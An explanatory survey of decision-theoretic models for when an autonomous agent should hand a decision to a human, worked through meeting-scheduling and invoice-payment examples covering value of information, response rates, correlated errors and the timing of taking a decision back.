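# When an autonomous agent should hand control to a human: decision-theoretic models

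## What is being decided when an agent hands control to a human?

In this literature, an agent is any program or machine that acts on someone's behalf, such as a calendar assistant, a planetary rover, a car that keeps its own lane, or a language model that books flights. Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to change, while it works, how much it decides alone rather than leaving to others. An agent eventually reaches a decision that a person could make better, but getting the person to make it takes time, and the person may be busy or may not answer.

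At ten to three, a scheduling agent has to tell the other attendees of a three o'clock meeting whether its user will be there. They are waiting for word before they leave their desks. The agent can only guess from a calendar and the user's approximate location. The user knows the answer but may be driving. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked on this kind of case in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* because it came up daily in Electric Elves, a system of personal agents that ran in their own research group. The case has nearly all the elements of the later models: an agent that can decide at once but badly, a user who would decide well but perhaps too late, and other people who are inconvenienced by the wait.

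### What the agent can do

The agent can act on its guess, either by announcing that the user is coming or by moving the meeting to quarter past. It can do nothing, which is also a choice because the attendees keep waiting. It can ask for advice, which means getting information from the user ("where are you?") but keeping the decision. It can give the user the authority to decide, which is called a handoff or transfer of control. It can also hand over the decision for a limited time and take it back if the user doesn't reply.

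Asking for advice is easy to confuse with handing over a decision; Scerri and colleagues call their handoff action "ask". An agent that asked for advice may discount an answer that looks wrong, such as "nearly there" from someone whose phone has not moved for an hour, but an agent that handed over the decision has to pass the answer on.

Taking a decision back is harder for a robot than for a calendar, because the world may have changed in the meantime. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, built a robot arm that shared the upkeep of an experiment panel with a person, who could choose which of them did each step. The person might forget to secure a fastener, or leave a tool at a slightly different angle from the one in the robot's model, so the robot used its cameras to look again for any item whose position it had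 not checked in a while.

Scerri and colleagues also let the agent change the schedule to gain time for a better decision. A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of handoffs, time limits and schedule changes that the agent follows until someone decides. For example, the agent might give the user five minutes to decide, then push the meeting back, then try the user again.

### What it has to weigh

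Six quantities recur in the models.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the meeting case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | The expected utility of the decision a given party would make, counting the cost of its errors | The agent guesses from a location; the user knows |
| Availability | The probability that a human who gets a request replies at all | Zero if the phone is off |
| Response rate | The chance per unit of time that a human who has not yet replied does so | High at a desk, low behind the wheel |
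| Accuracy | The probability that a reply is correct | Users misjudge traffic |
| Wait cost | The loss that builds up while nobody has decided | Attendees walk to a room for nothing |
| Interruption cost | The loss a request imposes on the human, apart from any delay to the task | The phone buzzes in the middle of a conversation |

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) gives several reasons why the human's decision quality may be higher. A person may understand the situation better, may be able to do things the machine cannot (a robot vacuum cleaner cannot climb stairs), or may do the same thing with more skill, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. Decision quality also changes with time. Users can usually predict more accurately whether they will make a meeting as it gets closer, so an agent with a day to spare may do best to wait before asking.

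Availability and response rate need separating because they call for different behaviour. An agent that keeps waiting will eventually get an answer if the response rate is low, but it may never get one if availability is low, and waiting then only adds to the wait cost.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, divide the interruption cost into a cost for notifying the human and a cost for the time the human spends answering. If the agent withdraws a question before anyone takes it up, only the notification cost applies. The interruption cost also depends on what the person is doing, so Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, want the timing and prominence of a request to reflect the user's current activity and the cost of delay.

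### Expected utility, and the rules that came before

Expected utility is the average worth of an option's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the agent puts the chance that its user will be on time at 0.7. Announcing that the user is coming is worth 10 if the user arrives and −20 if the user does not. (These numbers, and those that follow, are only for illustration.) The expected utility of the announcement is then

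0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

Moving the meeting to 3:15 is worth, say, 2, whether or not the user could have arrived by 3:00. An agent acting alone should therefore move the meeting, which gives a decision quality of 2. The announcement is better only when the probability that the user arrives on time exceeds about 0.73.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) reduces the choice to thresholds on the probability that the user wants help. Its test system, LookOut, read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. Asking is usually better than acting if the user doesn't want help and worse if the user does, so asking is best in a middle range of probabilities. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the threshold for acting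 is higher then.

Other designers used shorter rules. Scerri and colleagues list four ideas from the work before theirs.

- Hand over when uncertain. Gunderson and Martin (1999) had the agent give up control whenever its uncertainty was high. The rule ignores the stakes. A 70% chance of being right is fine for a lunch order and poor for a meeting with the director.
- Hand over when an error would be harmful. Scerri and colleagues attribute this to Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*. Taken alone, it ignores how likely the error is and whether the human would avoid it.
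- Hand over when the agent lacks the ability, as in a system by Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996). This is hard to dispute where it applies, but it gives no guidance in the common case where the agent can decide, only worse than the human would.
- Hand over when expected utility favours it. Horvitz, this time with Jacobs and Hovel (1999), compared the expected utility of a transfer with that of acting alone, which brings probability and stakes into one sum.

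All of these rules cover only the choice between acting and handing over control. If the agent hands over, it waits. Scerri and colleagues object that LookOut, too, makes no allowance for a reply that never comes. This is true of its calculation, whose thresholds include no term for a missing reply or for the harm that waiting does to other people. The objection is a little unfair to the software, which withdrew its question after a while and waited longer when the user seemed more likely to want help.

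### Planning for a reply that may not come

In the meeting case, the user says "coming" with probability 0.7, which leads to a result worth 10, and otherwise asks for a later start, worth 2. The user's decision quality is therefore 7.6 on average. The agent's is 2, so a handoff can gain at most 5.6, which is an instance of what decision theorists call the value of information. The actual gain depends on whether the reply arrives and what the agent does if it doesn't.

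A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model for choices that are linked in this way. A state describes everything that matters at one moment, which here means the time, who holds the decision, and whether a reply has come. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as hand over, wait, or move the meeting. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and rewards give the gain or loss at each step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

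Suppose a user who has not yet replied has a 0.5 probability of replying in any five-minute period, and each request carries a penalty of 1 for the interruption. Waiting from 2:50 to 2:55 carries a penalty of 1. Waiting from 2:55 to 3:00 carries a penalty of 4, because by then people have to set off whether or not they have heard. The calculation starts at the end and works backwards.

At five to three, the agent has sent its request but has had no reply. Moving the meeting now is worth 2. If the agent waits until three, there is an even chance that it will receive a decision worth 7.6 and an even chance that it will have to move the meeting anyway. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 7.6 + 0.5 × 2 − 4 = 0.8, so the agent should move the meeting now.

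At ten to three, the agent can already work out what it would do at five to three, so it can value handing over at 0.5 × 7.6 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 − 1 = 2.8, compared with 2 for moving the meeting straight away. The best policy is therefore to hand over at ten to three and take the decision back five minutes later if the user hasn't replied. If the chance of a reply in those five minutes were below about 0.36, the agent would do better to move the meeting without asking. Making the first request at five to three would be a mistake, although neither party's decision quality has changed since ten to three.

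Every reply is correct in this sum, as it is in the meeting model of Scerri and colleagues. Their model has the same parts as this toy version but divides time much more finely, so it has 2,800 states for each meeting. A standard algorithm computes the policy.

An MDP also assumes that the agent can see the state. In the meeting case, it cannot see whether the user will turn up, which is the fact that matters most. Scerri and colleagues included the user's location in the state as a proxy, since someone who is away from the department shortly before a meeting is unlikely to be on time. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) handles hidden states more generally. The agent acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

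The agent updates its belief as evidence arrives. It starts with a 0.7 probability that the user will arrive on time, and then a reading places the user's phone across town. Suppose such readings occur in 20% of cases where the user arrives on time and 80% of cases where the user is late. The on-time case then has weight 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the late case 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the new probability of an on-time arrival is 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. In a POMDP, the policy gives an action for every belief. Silence is also evidence. If the phone might be off, each minute without a reply makes that more likely and a reply in the next minute less likely. The human's condition can be hidden too, and Zilberstein stresses that a system may be unsure whether its operator is able to take over.

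### Where the models came from

Adjustable autonomy developed in space and robotics work in the 1990s. Dorais and colleagues, writing about crewed missions to Mars, treated autonomy as something that a user, another system or the system itself could change during operation. A radio signal can take up to forty minutes to travel to Mars and back, which is too long for anyone on Earth to steer a rover on a lengthy mission, and nobody could build a rover that handled everything alone. Dorais and colleagues also thought it simpler to build a system that can call on a human than one that must handle any situation.

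Research on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which software and user can each take the lead, added the disruption of interrupting someone to the decision. Horvitz included it in the same calculation as the benefit of helping. In 2002, work on transfer-of-control strategies added the possibility that the human doesn't answer and the effect of delays on colleagues who are waiting. Work on semi-autonomous vehicles and robots added the time a person needs to get ready to take over. Zilberstein uses "semi-autonomous" for systems that can run alone under some conditions but may need a human to finish the task, and he asks that they stay in a safe state until help arrives.

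Language-model agents have brought the question into ordinary office work and widened the range of things an agent may be unsure about. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model assign a probability to each possible meaning of an underspecified request and ask the user only when the expected gain outweighs the burden on the user. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out that an agent makes this choice even when nobody has designed it in, because each time it sends a command to another program, it has chosen not to refer the matter to a human.

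The old rules about uncertainty, harm and ability are still used in practice, sometimes with a spending limit added. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has agents escalate to a human when their estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, when an action is irreversible, or when its cost exceeds a set budget. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) lists low confidence, ambiguous inputs and cases outside the agent's permitted scope as triggers. For long tasks, the *Guide* suggests that the agent pause, notify someone by email or chat, and resume on approval, but its escalation formula has no term for how long the wait might be.

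## When is it worth asking a human who may be wrong?

The simplest form of the problem assumes that the human answers at once. Horvitz worked it out for a system that is unsure only about whether the user has a certain goal. The system can act or hold back, and the user may or may not have the goal, so there are four outcomes, each with its own utility.

| | User has the goal | User does not |
|---|---|---|
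| System acts | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| System holds back | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are

acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

holding back: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G).

Each is a straight line when plotted against p. The lines cross at a threshold, p*, and acting is better above it. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, had already put this threshold into a compact form for medical diagnosis:

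p* = C / (C + B).

Compared with holding back, acting yields a gain of B if the guess is right and a loss of C if it is wrong.

Suppose an agent pays invoices for a small company. Paying a genuine invoice gains 10, paying a fraudulent one loses 50, and leaving an invoice unpaid gives 0. The agent should therefore pay only if the probability that the invoice is genuine is above 50/60, or about 83%. It is 90% sure that the next invoice is genuine, so without any help it should pay. The expected value of paying is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

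The threshold for acting depends on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that a user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold. A larger screen also lowers it, because an unwanted window covers less of what the user was looking at.

### Asking as a third option

Asking the user adds two more outcomes, with utilities u(D,G) and u(D,¬G), where D stands for dialogue, and so adds a third line to the graph. The dialogue line lies above the action line at low p and below it at high p. It is the highest of the three lines in a middle range, and the ends of that range are Horvitz's two thresholds.

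If questions are annoying enough, at every value of p some other option beats dialogue, so the middle range disappears and the system should never ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for any finite set of options whose utilities are straight lines in p. The best option at each p is the one whose line is highest, so the choice changes only where the highest lines cross. An option whose line is never highest can be ignored.

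LookOut applied the two thresholds inside Microsoft Outlook, using probabilities from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. When the probability was above the upper threshold, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it found only a vague phrase such as "later in the week", it showed the whole week and left the user to choose the hour. When the probability was between the thresholds, it asked the user whether to help, either in a dialog box or through an animated character that listened for "sure" or "go away". It continued to learn by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar soon afterwards.

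Users could enter their own utilities, from which LookOut computed the thresholds, or set the thresholds directly. Setting them directly is sensible, since few people know how much an unwanted calendar window bothers them, but it implicitly fixes a ratio of harm to benefit. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. He gives timing data from several users but doesn't compare LookOut with a version that lacked the thresholds, so the case for the thresholds rests on his argument.

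LookOut asked people about their own intentions, which they rarely get wrong, but a manager asked whether an invoice is genuine may well be wrong. In that case, the two dialogue utilities depend on how accurate the manager's answers are.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected utility of the best decision after hearing an answer, minus the expected utility of the best decision now, leaving out the cost of asking. Let V(p) be the expected utility of the best option when the probability is p, and let p_y be the probability after answer y. Then

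value of information = Σ P(y) × V(p_y) − V(p),

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

A perfect answer is always true. In the invoice case, the agent would hear "genuine" 90% of the time, pay, and gain 10. It would hear "fraudulent" the other 10% and leave the invoice alone, so its average gain would be 9. Paying without asking gains 4 on average, so a perfect answer is worth 5. No information about this invoice can be worth more than that.

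Now suppose the bank refunds most of a fraudulent payment, so a mistake loses only 1. Paying at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9. A perfect answer raises this to 9, so the answer is worth 0.1. That is a fiftieth of what it was worth before, even though the agent is just as unsure.

Uncertainty is a poor trigger for asking, even when the stakes stay the same. With the loss back at 50, a perfect answer is worth 5 to an agent that is 90% sure. It is also worth 5 to an agent that is 50% sure, which would otherwise leave the invoice unpaid and miss a gain of 10 half the time. The value peaks at about 8.3 when the agent is 83% sure, because paying and not paying are then equally good. An agent told to ask whenever its confidence falls below 80% would skip the question at 90% with 50 at stake, but ask at 70% with 1 at stake, when even a perfect answer is worth only 0.3. Dong and colleagues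 similarly criticize confidence thresholds in language-model agents because designers have to retune the thresholds for every task.

An answer that cannot change the decision has no value, however surprising it is. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of planning tasks where a language model must ask an operator for missing facts. A sweet manufacturer's records contain wrong prices for two ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the planner gains nothing by asking for it. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

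The agent should ask when the value of information exceeds the cost of asking, and that cost changes from minute to minute. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes the Notification Platform, a Microsoft system that inferred what the user was attending to from a calendar, a microphone, a camera and computer activity. It then put a dollar value on each possible alert, net of the disruption. This value included only the benefit of telling the user now rather than letting them find the message later. An agent should value its questions the same way. If the manager is going to review the invoices at noon anyway, asking at eleven gets the answer only an hour sooner.

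### When the human is right only some of the time

Let the manager be right with probability q, whether the invoice is genuine or fraudulent, and suppose the agent hands over the decision.

| Invoice | Manager's decision | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Pay | 0.9q | 10 |
| Genuine | Don't pay | 0.9(1 − q) | 0 |
| Fraudulent | Pay | 0.1(1 − q) | −50 |
| Fraudulent | Don't pay | 0.1q | 0 |

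The manager's decision quality is therefore 9q − 5(1 − q), or 14q − 5. The agent's is 4, so handing off changes expected utility by 14q − 9. The change is zero at q = 9/14, or about 64%. It is 3.6 for a manager who is right 90% of the time and 0.8 for one who is right 70% of the time.

The manager should take over from the agent, despite being right 70% of the time to the agent's 90%, because the manager's errors cost less on average. The agent's errors all consist of paying fraudulent invoices, which loses 50 each time, whereas most of the manager's consist of rejecting genuine ones, which forgoes 10.

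Suppose next that each question costs 1. For an agent with confidence p, asking and then following the reply is worth

10pq − 50(1 − p)(1 − q) − 1.

With q = 0.9 this simplifies to 14p − 6, a dialogue line like Horvitz's, which runs from −6 when the invoice is certainly fraudulent to 8 when it is certainly genuine. Asking beats not paying, which gives 0, when p is above 6/14, or about 43%. It beats paying, which gives 60p − 50, when p is below 44/46, or about 96%. With q = 0.7 the line is 22p − 16, and the range in which asking is best shrinks to between 73% and 89%. An agent that is 90% sure the invoice is genuine should therefore ask a manager with q = 0.9, but should pay without asking if the manager has q = 0.7.

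| Manager is right | Handoff, agent 90% sure | Advice, agent 90% sure | Agent confidence at which asking is best, if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +5 | 5 | 10% to 98% |
| 90% | +3.6 | 3.6 | 43% to 96% |
| 70% | +0.8 | 0.8 | 73% to 89% |
| 60% | −0.6 | 0 | 81% to 85% |
| 50% | −2 | 0 | Never |

The handoff and advice columns exclude the cost of asking. When the manager's accuracy is below 56%, asking is never the best choice, as in the result of Tang, Cao and colleagues.

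Real people also give unhelpful answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) models this for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task. The robot can try the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. A scripted stand-in for the person names the true cause 80% of the time and a false cause 5% of the time. The other 15% of the time, it gives a reply like "hard to say from here", and the robot falls back on its own diagnosis.

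A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80% accuracy, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8. The robot should ask when its accuracy is below about 59%. There is only one break-even point because this robot has to try some repair; it has no option like leaving the invoice unpaid. Doubling the penalty for asking to 6 lowers the break-even point to 24%, and with a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

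A robot can value information from its own sensors in the same way as information from a human. In the simulation, force readings identified the cause of an object slipping from the gripper with about 99% accuracy, compared with 55% for the best classifier using camera images. A robot with such force readings has little reason to ask a human why it dropped an object.

### Why advice cannot hurt and a handoff can

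The two columns in the table of managers diverge at 60%. We can see why by splitting the agent's expected utility from paying according to the manager's reply.

| Reply | Contribution of paying, q = 0.7 | Contribution of paying, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| "Genuine" | 6.3 − 1.5 = 4.8 | 5.4 − 2.0 = 3.4 |
| "Fraudulent" | 2.7 − 3.5 = −0.8 | 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Not paying contributes 0 in every case. With the 70% manager, the agent does better by not paying after a warning, which raises its total from 4 to 4.8. A warning from the 60% manager is too weak to change the agent's decision, so it pays anyway and still gets 4. The advice is useless but does no harm. If the agent had handed over the decision, the manager's refusal would have stood and the company would have lost the 0.6.

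This holds for any decision. An agent that hears the reply first can pick the best option for each reply, and it can always ignore the reply and do what it would have done anyway. The sum of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. Philosophers call the result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version in Frank Ramsey's unpublished notes from the 1920s.

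The theorem concerns expected outcomes. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates this with a racing tipster whom the listener doesn't fully trust. The tip may turn out to be misleading, but if it is free, the listener expects to do at least as well by hearing it as by not hearing it.

Skyrms also notes that the proof assumes the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best option. The proof further assumes that asking does not change the facts, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. An agent that checks an invoice by ringing the supplier may break this condition if the supplier is the fraudster.

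Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception to the theorem. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand has sixty possible positions, and can tell the position only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, the observer can narrow it down only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on "even" and loses. If the hand points at an even number, the observer bets on "odd" and also loses. An observer who knows this in advance should refuse to look. The example depends on the observer receiving evidence without being able to tell exactly what it was, and Ahmed and Salow grant that this description is open to dispute. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague to give a single probability. Neither exception applies to an agent that has a definite probability and gets a clear yes or no.

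An agent that weighs advice correctly can benefit even from a bad adviser. If the manager were right only 20% of the time, an agent that knew this could gain 2.2 by doing the opposite of what the manager recommended, whereas handing that manager the decision would lose 6.2.

Some planning models treat human input only as advice. In *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022), a person with their own view of the situation can recommend one action at each step, but only the agent acts. *Learning to Trust* (2025) adds an action for requesting a suggestion and penalizes its use. The agent treats the reply as an observation and updates its belief according to how reliable it thinks the person is. In one test problem, a target keeps moving while the agent asks, so the delay also counts against asking.

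By these calculations, advice is always at least as good as a handoff, but there are two reasons an agent might still give up the decision. The first is that a yes or no conveys only a little of what the manager knows. A manager who controls the payment might pay half now or call a contact at the supplier, options the agent had not listed. The second is that advice is only guaranteed to be at least as good if the agent weighs it correctly. An agent that is wrong about its own reliability, or underrates the manager, will overrule good warnings. The off-switch game, a model in which a machine decides whether to let a person turn it off, involves a similar comparison.

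### Errors that human and agent share

A single accuracy figure for the manager hides something important. The agent is about to pay, so it needs help only with the invoices that are fraudulent. Let a be the probability that the manager approves a genuine invoice, and b the probability that the manager catches a fraudulent one. The handoff is then worth

9a + 5b − 9,

which is 14q − 9 when a and b both equal q.

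If the manager's overall accuracy stays at 90% while b varies, with a adjusting to compensate, the formula reduces to 4b. If the manager catches 90% of the frauds, the value of asking is 3.6, as before. If the same tricks fool both the agent and the manager, and the manager catches only half the frauds, the value is 2. If the manager catches a fifth, it is 0.8, the same as for the earlier manager who was right 70% of the time and caught 70% of the frauds. A manager who approves everything is still right 90% of the time, but asking that manager is worth nothing. At a cost of 1 per question, the agent should ask only if the manager would catch more than a quarter of the frauds it is about to pay for.

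Humans and language models share errors, though less than two language models do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared panels of three human raters with a model on judgements about AI safety. The panels were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, against 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. A referee who always picked the right answer when either party had it would have scored 78% to 79% with a human panel and a model, and 75% with the two models. If the panel's and the model's errors had been independent, the referee would have scored about 87% with that pair. These figures are upper bounds because no such referee exists, but they suggest that a second opinion from a person is worth more than one from another model of similar accuracy.

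In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) also found positively correlated errors, both in forecasting and in predicting social-science results. Telling the language model to focus on factors others might have missed lowered the correlation but did not reliably remove it. They study when a person gains from a model's advice, but their mathematics applies equally to a model taking advice from a person.

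If the decision-maker knows exactly how the adviser's estimates relate to the truth, any advice that adds something new will help. The condition is much stricter if the decision-maker knows only that the adviser is at least somewhat informative. In the basic model, where each party makes a noisy numerical estimate, the decision-maker can be sure of gaining only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in its own estimates that is noise).

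Here γ is the largest covariance that the two parties' errors might have, and δ is the smallest covariance that the adviser's estimates might have with the truth. The condition always holds when the errors are negatively correlated. If they are positively correlated, they must overlap less the more accurate the decision-maker is. A very accurate agent that knows little about its manager's record therefore has no guarantee that it can make good use of the manager's opinion.

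Overlap does more damage if the agent fails to notice it. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that an invoice is genuine, which is just below the threshold for paying. The manager, whom the agent believes to be right 70% of the time, says it is genuine. If the agent treats this as new evidence, its confidence rises to 0.56/0.62, or about 90%, and it pays. But if the manager only looked at the same supplier record that the agent had already read, the probability is still 80%, and paying is worth −2. Even though the advice was free, it leaves the company worse off because the agent counted the same evidence twice.

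*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system and treats the evidence they share as independent. When the two share little evidence, even a weak adviser improves the person's decisions. When they share a moderate amount, a weak adviser makes the decisions worse, and only a good enough one improves them. When they share a lot, whichever of the two is better should decide alone. An agent that consulted a human and made the same mistake about shared evidence would have the same problem, so before asking, it needs some idea of what the human has seen that it has not.

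### Questions that only help together

Suppose the company has two managers who are each right 60% of the time, independently. Asking only one of them is worth 0 to the agent that is 90% sure, because a single warning lowers its confidence to about 86%, which is still above the threshold for paying. Two warnings lower it to 80%, so it should refuse. Both managers warn of fraud in 18% of cases, and in those cases refusing is better than paying by 2 on average, so asking both is worth 0.36.

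An agent that values questions one at a time would miss this. Heckerman and colleagues call that procedure myopic and note that it is inconsistent, because it values each question as if it were the last and then allows another. The correct method is to consider every possible sequence of questions, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of questions. They propose a compromise for when no single question is worth its cost. The agent ranks the questions by value minus cost, then values the top two as a batch, then the top three, and so on. If any batch is worth its total cost, the agent asks the first question in the ranking and repeats the process with what it has learned.

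It is less clear how much the myopic shortcut loses in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 test by Gorry on a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which valuing one test at a time did not significantly reduce accuracy. The shortcut probably does little harm when most tests are informative on their own, but it is riskier when only strong evidence would change the decision. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease, where neither the doctor's observations nor the AI system's analysis would be enough to justify treatment, but the two together might be.

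In planning problems too, the value of one answer can depend on the others, because constraints interact. In another task from Tang, Fan and colleagues, the planner schedules door-to-door rides for two vehicles without knowing some of that day's facts. They score each missing fact by its regret, the loss that even the safest plan may suffer if the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. Regret runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is as bad as a plan that nobody can carry out. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 when the planner has only the records, but 0.141 once it has learned all the other missing facts. An early return time for one of the vehicles has a regret of 0.353 on the records alone, but 0.007 once the other facts are known. A planner that considered one question at a time would ask about the return time first and, on the records alone, would find no value in asking about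 the ride limit. The method of Dong and colleagues, in which a language model simulates the replies to each candidate question, also looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early.

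## How long should the agent wait before taking the decision back?

The managers who checked invoices in the last section replied at once, but when replies take time, the agent needs a limit on how long to wait. Scerri and colleagues calculate this limit from how well each party decides, the probability of a reply at each moment, the loss caused by waiting, and the loss and other effects of changing the schedule.

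A transfer-of-control strategy can be written as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A has the agent decide, and D changes the schedule to gain time, for example by postponing a meeting. A number in brackets is a time limit, so H(5)A gives the human five minutes, after which the agent decides. H on its own means the agent hands over the decision and waits for as long as it takes. In HDA, the agent hands over the decision, postpones the meeting if no reply has come, gives the human more time, and then decides. An agent whose processor is busy with more urgent work might follow ADH, in which it tries to decide, postpones the meeting if it can't do so in time, and then turns to the human. When the letters have no numbers, each step happens at the time that gives the highest expected utility.

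### The expected utility of A, H and HA

Let Q_A(t) and Q_H(t) be the decision quality of the agent and the human at time t, and W(t) the wait cost that has built up by then. Let f(t) be the probability density of the human's reply time, so that the chance of a reply in a short interval dt is f(t) × dt. If the agent decides at once,

EU(A) = Q_A(0) − W(0).

If it hands over and waits indefinitely, each possible reply time contributes the quality of the human's decision minus the wait cost at that moment:

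EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt.

The wait cost never falls. It stops rising at a deadline, by which the delay has done all the harm it can. If the agent sets a time limit T, either the human replies before T or the agent decides at T:

EU(HA) = ∫₀^T f(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

These equations leave out the interruption cost, which Scerri and colleagues add only in the MDP they built from the model. This cost is a fixed amount to subtract from H and HA. It can make a handoff not worth starting, but it doesn't affect when the agent should take the decision back, because by then the agent has already interrupted the human.

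### The take-back rule

Scerri and colleagues work the equations out for a human whose response rate is a constant r, so the chance that the human is still silent at time t is e^(−rt) and the average reply time is 1/r. Both decision qualities are constant too. Let g be the gap between them, Q_H − Q_A. The best time limit comes from differentiating EU(HA) with respect to T, which gives

e^(−rT) × [r × g − W′(T)],

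where W′(T) is the marginal wait cost, the rate at which the cost is rising at time T.

The first factor is the chance that the decision is still open, and it is always positive. The sign therefore depends on the bracket, which compares the gain and loss from waiting a moment longer. In the next minute, the human replies with a probability of about r, and a reply is worth g more than the agent's own decision. The minute costs W′(T). The agent should wait as long as r × g is larger, and take the decision back when

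W′(T) = r × g.

Suppose the user's decision about the meeting is worth 30 more than the agent's, and the wait cost after t minutes is e^(0.2t) − 1. It is 1.7 after five minutes, 6.4 after ten and 54 after twenty, as people who were chatting in the meeting room begin to leave. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes when their agents used a dialog box on the user's workstation and an hour when they used a handheld Palm device.

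If a user takes five minutes to reply on average, r is 0.2 and r × g is 6. The marginal wait cost, 0.2 × e^(0.2t), reaches 6 after 17 minutes. If a user takes an hour on average, r × g is only 0.5, and the marginal wait cost reaches that after 4.6 minutes. The agent should therefore give the slow user less time than the fast one. The chance that they reply within their limits is 97% for the fast user and 7% for the slow one.

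The next table shows how much each limit gains, on average, compared with the agent deciding at once.

| Time limit | Average reply time 5 minutes | Average reply time 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 minutes | 17.1 | 0.8 |
| 17 minutes | 25.6 | −16 |

Even with the best limit, asking the slow user gains only 0.8, so an interruption cost of 1 would rule it out. The table also shows that an agent that confuses the two users gives up 8.5 if it takes the decision back from the fast user too early, and about twice that if it waits 17 minutes for the slow one.

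The user may also change from one type to the other during the wait. Suppose the agent sent its question to the workstation, and after eight minutes it sees the user leave the building with only the Palm. By then the marginal wait cost is about 1, which is below 6 but above 0.5. The agent should take the decision back immediately, even though it had planned to wait another nine minutes.

The rule multiplies the gap by the response rate, so the person who would make the best decision may not be the best person to ask. Suppose the user has an assistant who knows the user's diary fairly well. The assistant's decision is worth 15 more than the agent's, and the user's is worth 30 more, but the assistant replies in five minutes on average while the user takes an hour. The agent should wait up to 13.5 minutes for the assistant, which gains 11.3 on average, compared with 0.8 for asking the user.

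The agent's own decision may improve while it waits, for example because it can see the user's phone getting closer. The rule then becomes

W′(T) = r × g + Q_A′(T),

where the last term is the rate of improvement. If the agent's and the slow user's decisions both improve by 1 a minute, the agent's limit rises from 4.6 minutes to about 10. Most of the reason for waiting is then that the agent will be able to make a better guess itself.

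### When the wait cost rises steadily

Both limits above depend on the wait cost accelerating. Suppose instead that it rises by a steady 2 a minute, with no deadline. The marginal wait cost is then always 2, while r × g is always 6 for the fast user and 0.5 for the slow one. Since 6 is more than 2 and 0.5 is less, the agent should wait indefinitely for the fast user and never hand over to the slow one.

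If the response rate is constant, then even after an hour's wait, a human who usually replies in five minutes is as likely to reply in the next minute as in the first. The agent still expects to wait five more minutes and lose another 10, for a decision worth 30 more than its own. It can't recover the 120 it has already lost, so the expected gain from waiting is 30 − 10 = 20, the same as before the handoff. For the slow user, the expected gain before the handoff is 30 − 120 = −90.

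If each minute of waiting costs the same, then, the agent only has to compare the average reply time with the gap divided by the cost per minute, which is 15 minutes here. The agent can accept a longer average reply time from a more accurate human. In the invoice example, the decision of a manager who was right 90% of the time was worth 3.6 more than the agent's, while a manager who was right 70% of the time added only 0.8. If each minute of delay costs 0.1, the first manager is worth waiting for if replies take less than 36 minutes on average, and the second only if they take less than 8.

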